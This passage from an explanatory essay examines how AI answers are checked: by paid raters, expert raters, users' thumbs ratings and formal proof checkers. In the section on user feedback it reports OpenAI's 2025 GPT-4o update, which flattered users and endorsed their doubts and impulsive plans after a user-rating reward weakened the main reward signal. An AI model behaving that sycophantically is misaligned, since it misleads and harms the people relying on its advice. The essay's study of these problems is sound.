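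These accounts describe raters' conditions and incentives, but we can't tell from them how often raters approve wrong answers. Five minutes may be enough to check some answers but not others, and a worker who feels rushed may still be right. Raters' own examples of catching mistakes are also hard to interpret. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had suggested ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, and called this "completely false". But in a 2013 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology concluded that a ginkgo extract probably does help, although the evidence was limited to hospital patients with schizophrenia. The model may have overstated the case, but the rater also seems to have been wrong to reject it so confidently.

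Employers' own figures can be just as hard to interpret. A GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the responses they saw. That target would measure correctness if someone had established the right answers independently, but only agreement if "accurate" meant matching a supervisor or other raters.

### What OpenAI's contractors do

OpenAI's recent practice is known mainly through leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's message, summarizes what the user wants, and rates and critiques several responses. According to one guide, an excellent response should show an understanding of the user's intent, give "helpful and accurate assistance", and be clear, natural and suitably warm. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review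 to improve its models.

Most people can do the second stage, since a careful reader can often tell what a user wants. The guide lists accuracy with warmth and clarity, although it is a different kind of requirement. A rater who can judge all the other qualities might give an explanation a high overall score without having established that it is accurate.

In a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, who must not use AI for their ratings. Other contractors check the ratings for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions call unreliable. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

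This is nearly the opposite of what Lauzon described at GlobalLogic, and it makes sense if the company wants independent human judgement. But a reviewer who finds no sign of AI learns only that the rating was probably the rater's own, so the school-leaver who approves "five" after reading the explanation carefully would pass.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted that this mattered, since hundreds of other people were rating too. It could matter a lot if such raters were common. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. If one in ten raters reverses every verdict, the group accepts 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, and the ratio falls to about 4.6. If those raters choose at random instead, it falls to about 6. However,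 raters can't systematically choose wrong answers unless they can tell them from right ones.

### Specialist raters

Developers have responded to harder questions partly by hiring people who know more. GlobalLogic had used "generalist raters" for Google's search engine and added "super raters" for Google's AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays a report in Wired. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 the data company Scale AI had gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, while OpenAI was relying more on suppliers such as Mercor, which specializes in finding experts.

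Using expert raters should help more than giving school-leavers another page of instructions, because a chemist has a real chance of noticing the missing structure of N₂O₃. How much it helps depends on whether the expert's knowledge matches the question, since a biologist with a doctorate may know no more about nitrogen oxides than a school-leaver does.

The label "expert" can hide such mismatches. For *Expertise as Proxy* (2026), Pota interviewed workers on platforms including Surge AI and Outlier, and found that developers and platforms define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field. The platforms grant the title opaquely and withdraw it arbitrarily. Pota also argues that the approach suits science better than the humanities, where it reduces expertise to remembering facts. The interviews can't show how accurate the experts' ratings are.

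Some workers' experiences support the criticism. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology, but that people without advanced degrees did the same work on all but one task. A business specialist at Outlier said a non-specialist had marked down their response. Managers often advised people in that position to raise their average by doing more tasks, which was easier than appealing.

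A company that wanted to rely on specialist ratings would therefore need to record, besides each rater's degree, what the rater was qualified to judge, whether the question fell within that field, and whether the rater had time to work on it. DeepMind came closer to this in another project from the early 2020s. As Lodoen and Orchard recount, Menick and colleagues used a "super group" of raters who had shown high agreement with experts. Selecting raters this way tests their performance on the task itself, though it still depends on the experts being right.

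### Feedback from users

Companies also collect ratings from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and users can mark any response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike paid raters, users have no training or written standard, and nobody reviews their ratings. But they know what they wanted and may later discover whether the advice worked, though they usually rate the response before then.

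This kind of feedback contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

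OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Users had favoured a model that gave worse advice, and the testers who noticed a problem had no figures to support their impression.

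The case is stronger evidence against using clicks as a reward than against paid ratings, since OpenAI blamed a change that reduced the influence of its existing reward signal. It also involved a fault that ordinary readers can recognize. Cox saw Project Lily guides that train contractors to mark down sycophancy, and a school-leaver can follow that instruction without knowing any chemistry. If a user insisted that the answer to the bridging-oxo question was five and the model agreed, the same school-leaver might spot the flattery but could not tell that the answer was wrong.

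### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians can sometimes verify a proof without relying on a reader's approval. They or an AI model write the claim and its proof in a formal language with exact definitions. A program called a proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A confident tone or a well-organized argument does not affect the result. Unless the checker is faulty, the false acceptance rate for the formal claim is zero.

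In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the expert referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that settled the doubts by rewriting the proof in a form that a program could check. They finished in 2014.

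People still have to confirm that the formal claim matches what they meant, and a small omission can make a large difference. For example, mathematicians have asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Anyone can make up a flow whose speed becomes infinite and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The difficulty is keeping it smooth. If the formal claim left out the smoothness requirement, the checker could accept a trivial proof, and the problem could still be announced as solved. Catching the omission takes someone who understands the problem, though reading the claim and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

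Like the digit-sum test for division by 9, the checker confirms the result without examining any ordinary-language explanation that comes with it.

A proof checker can't settle most questions that raters see, because the answers depend on facts about the world as well as on logic. It could confirm that a count of bridged compounds follows from a list of their structures. But if the list left out the second structure of N₂O₃, the checker would still confirm a count of five, because that count follows from the incomplete list.
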